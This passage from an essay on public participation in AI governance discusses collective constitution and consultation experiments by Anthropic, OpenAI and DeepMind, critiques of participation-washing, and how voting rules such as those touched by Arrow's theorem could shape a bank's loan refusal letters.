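A simple count would rank the short letter first, but group-aware consensus would rank the named person higher because neither group mostly opposes it. In the real experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, or roughly 85% support in each group. The median score was 0.70. Huang and colleagues also calculated how evenly people split on each statement, from 0 for unanimity to 1 for a tie. The median was 0.25, roughly a seven-to-one vote.

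The participants agreed on a lot, but many of the statements were easy to agree with. Klingefjord and colleagues quote, for example, "The AI should always do the right thing", which gives a designer no guidance. The participants also didn't say which principle should prevail when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left that to the model, and note that such choices need much more human input.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about equally well in language and mathematics. It was a research model, so the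 vote didn't determine how Anthropic's products behaved. In 2024, however, Anthropic said it had added a principle about disability rights, drawn from this project, to the constitution it was then using.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this objection, because a third of the participants could keep a statement out. But it protects only the groups the software detects. Blind people are a small minority with varied opinions, so they would probably be spread across both groups, and even their unanimous opposition would barely change a score.

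### OpenAI asks a thousand people

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 questions on which opinions differ, ranked four chatbot responses to each question and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

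The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. OpenAI concedes that the reasoning model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text. The participants also never read the Spec, and OpenAI didn't check its proposed changes with them.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. It also postponed allowing erotica for adults, despite wide support, until it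 had better safeguards.

A ranking doesn't show why someone prefers a response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same participants, who also rated and wrote criteria for good answers. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man marrying several women) in rural Senegal, the favoured criteria included adding relevant Islamic context and leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria and a shorter one that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question. The shorter set omits both of these criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

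When people later compared new responses, they preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria in only a little over 60% of individual comparisons. But the scores matched the group's average ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. So a company that used such criteria to design letters could please applicants on average and still often misjudge what an individual applicant would prefer.

### The Habermas Machine

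In experiments reported in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using AI to help people find common ground. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public deliberation. The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, most of them in small groups that discussed political questions in writing.

Each member wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several possible group statements, while another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members criticised the winner, the system revised it in response, and they voted again.

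Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement among participants rose afterwards by about eight percentage points on average. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The researchers replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

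The experiment didn't change any policy, because no government or company had promised to act on the statements. It also measured agreement with a text, which a skilful writer can win by being vague. Many published AI principles win support this way.

### From chatbots to refusal letters

None of these three projects covered how a bank or employer should explain a decision about a particular person. The chatbot projects concerned model behaviour, and the Habermas Machine produced policy statements. The most relevant principle in the American public's constitution was that answers should be clear, concise and easy to understand. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) that followed the consultation says people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. This commits OpenAI to publishing general rules, but an applicant couldn't learn from them why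 a bank had refused her a loan.

Recent studies of explanations, including those at Daimler Truck and by Schmude and colleagues, record what people need but don't let them make any of the decisions. The 2019 juries still seem to be the best example of public deliberation informing official guidance on explanations.

The same procedures could still be used for AI explanations. Applicants could use Polis to propose and vote on what a refusal letter should contain. Alternatively, they could rank four letters about a fictional refusal and write criteria for a good letter. An AI mediator like the Habermas Machine could draft a compromise between people who want advice and people who want evidence of discrimination.

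But people can't vote on what is true, so the bank would have to test every proposed letter against its model. They could choose which true statements to include, though they couldn't remove anything the law requires. Most people who use a chatbot can judge its responses straight away, whereas an applicant may not know what a letter should have told her until she tries to challenge the decision. Participants should therefore attempt an appeal with each letter before they vote on it.

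### Consultation without power

Mona Sloane and colleagues argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that companies can use participation to make a system look legitimate without sharing control, which they call "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from consultation and from participation as justice, in which people have a lasting relationship with the designers and real influence. The ICO's exercise was consultation, and so was OpenAI's, since OpenAI's staff could reject any proposal. The public constitution came closer to letting participants decide, because a formula selected its principles from their votes. But the researchers chose the formula and the cut-off, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the result.

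Organisers can reply that they remain responsible for what they do. A company can't escape liability for discrimination by saying that participants voted for it. OpenAI also had a serious reason for rejecting individually targeted political content. Consultation can also change things without binding anyone, as the principle about disability rights shows.

The reply justifies keeping a veto, but not every decision. Ines's bank could announce in advance which questions applicants will settle, such as how many reasons the letter gives and whether it mentions the savings account. It could reserve the right to overrule them on specified grounds, such as the law or the cost of defaults, and publish its reasons each time. A sceptic could then look for a choice that the applicants made and the bank disliked. If none appeared after several years, Sloane's suspicion would be reasonable.

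### Who takes part, and what they are asked

The people in these projects don't represent everyone whom AI systems affect. The Americans who wrote the constitution had all heard of generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. A large sample doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it may include only a few people from a small group. In a random sample of 1,000, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If 30 of those people were born abroad and had been refused a loan, the margin for that group would be about 18 points.

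For a refusal letter, the general public may also be the wrong group to consult. A bank could invite more refused applicants, including people with poor English or no internet access, and pay them for their time, but it would still miss anyone too discouraged to reply. Defenders of citizens' juries add that 18 people are there to reach an informed judgement, not to measure opinion precisely. That is a fair defence of the method, but the Manchester and Coventry juries disagreed about job recruitment, which shows why one jury's judgement shouldn't settle a policy.

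Organisers also influence the result by choosing the questions. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and the British juries could choose only from three systems that someone else had defined. If a bank asked a language model to draft the candidate letters, the drafts might be too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading models. It recommends prompting a model to make its candidates differ from each other.

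It helps to let participants add their own options, as Polis does, although the organisers still moderate them. The bank could also word the question differently for half the participants. If support for publishing approval rates fell from 80% to 40% when the question mentioned that the letter would be a page longer, the bank would learn that many people supported the idea only when the extra length wasn't mentioned.

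### When the voting rule decides

Suppose the bank has recruited the right people and asked good questions. The letter will contain the decision and the main facts, with room for one more item. The bank asks 100 applicants to vote on whether to add advice on how to qualify, the bank's reasons for its scoring rule, or approval rates for different groups.

| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
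|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want the loan soon | 40 | Advice | Reasons | Rates |
| Want to dispute the rule | 35 | Reasons | Rates | Advice |
| Suspect discrimination | 25 | Rates | Advice | Reasons |

The last group prefers advice to reasons because its members can test the advice but don't trust the reasons the bank gives. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Advice beats reasons by 65 votes to 35, reasons beat rates by 75 to 25, and rates beat advice by 60 to 40, so whichever letter the bank sends, most applicants would have preferred a different one.

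The outcome depends on how the bank counts:

- If the letter with the most first choices wins, the bank sends advice, with 40 votes.
- If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, it sends reasons, which get 110 points against 105 for advice and 85 for rates.
- If applicants first choose between advice and reasons and then compare the winner with rates, it sends rates.

A bank that knew the rankings could get any letter it wanted by choosing the voting rule, and truthfully say that the applicants had voted for it. Group-aware consensus wouldn't help if everyone approved of their top two letters and opposed the third. Each letter would have no support in one group, so all three would score zero.

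The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no rule for combining everyone's rankings into a group ranking can meet three reasonable conditions in every case. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, no one person may dictate the result, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem shows that cycles can defeat any such rule, but it doesn't show that they are common. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their moral graph, although they asked about gains in wisdom rather than ordinary preferences. When a cycle does occur, organisers can use a rule that handles it sensibly. The Habermas Machine's simulated elections used one that disregards the narrowest majority in a three-way cycle like this. Here that is the 60–40 vote for rates over advice, so advice would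 win. The bank should announce such a rule before anyone votes and publish the rankings afterwards, so people can see whether another rule would have given a different result.

Discussion can also remove a cycle. If people see the options as lying along one line, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycle. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation tends to move groups closer to this pattern. The cycle in the bank's vote would disappear if the 25 applicants who suspect discrimination ranked reasons above advice. Reasons would then beat advice by 60 to 40 and rates by 75 to 25. But those applicants ranked reasons last because they don't trust the bank. They would have good grounds to change their minds only if someone outside the bank had checked that its stated reasons were true.
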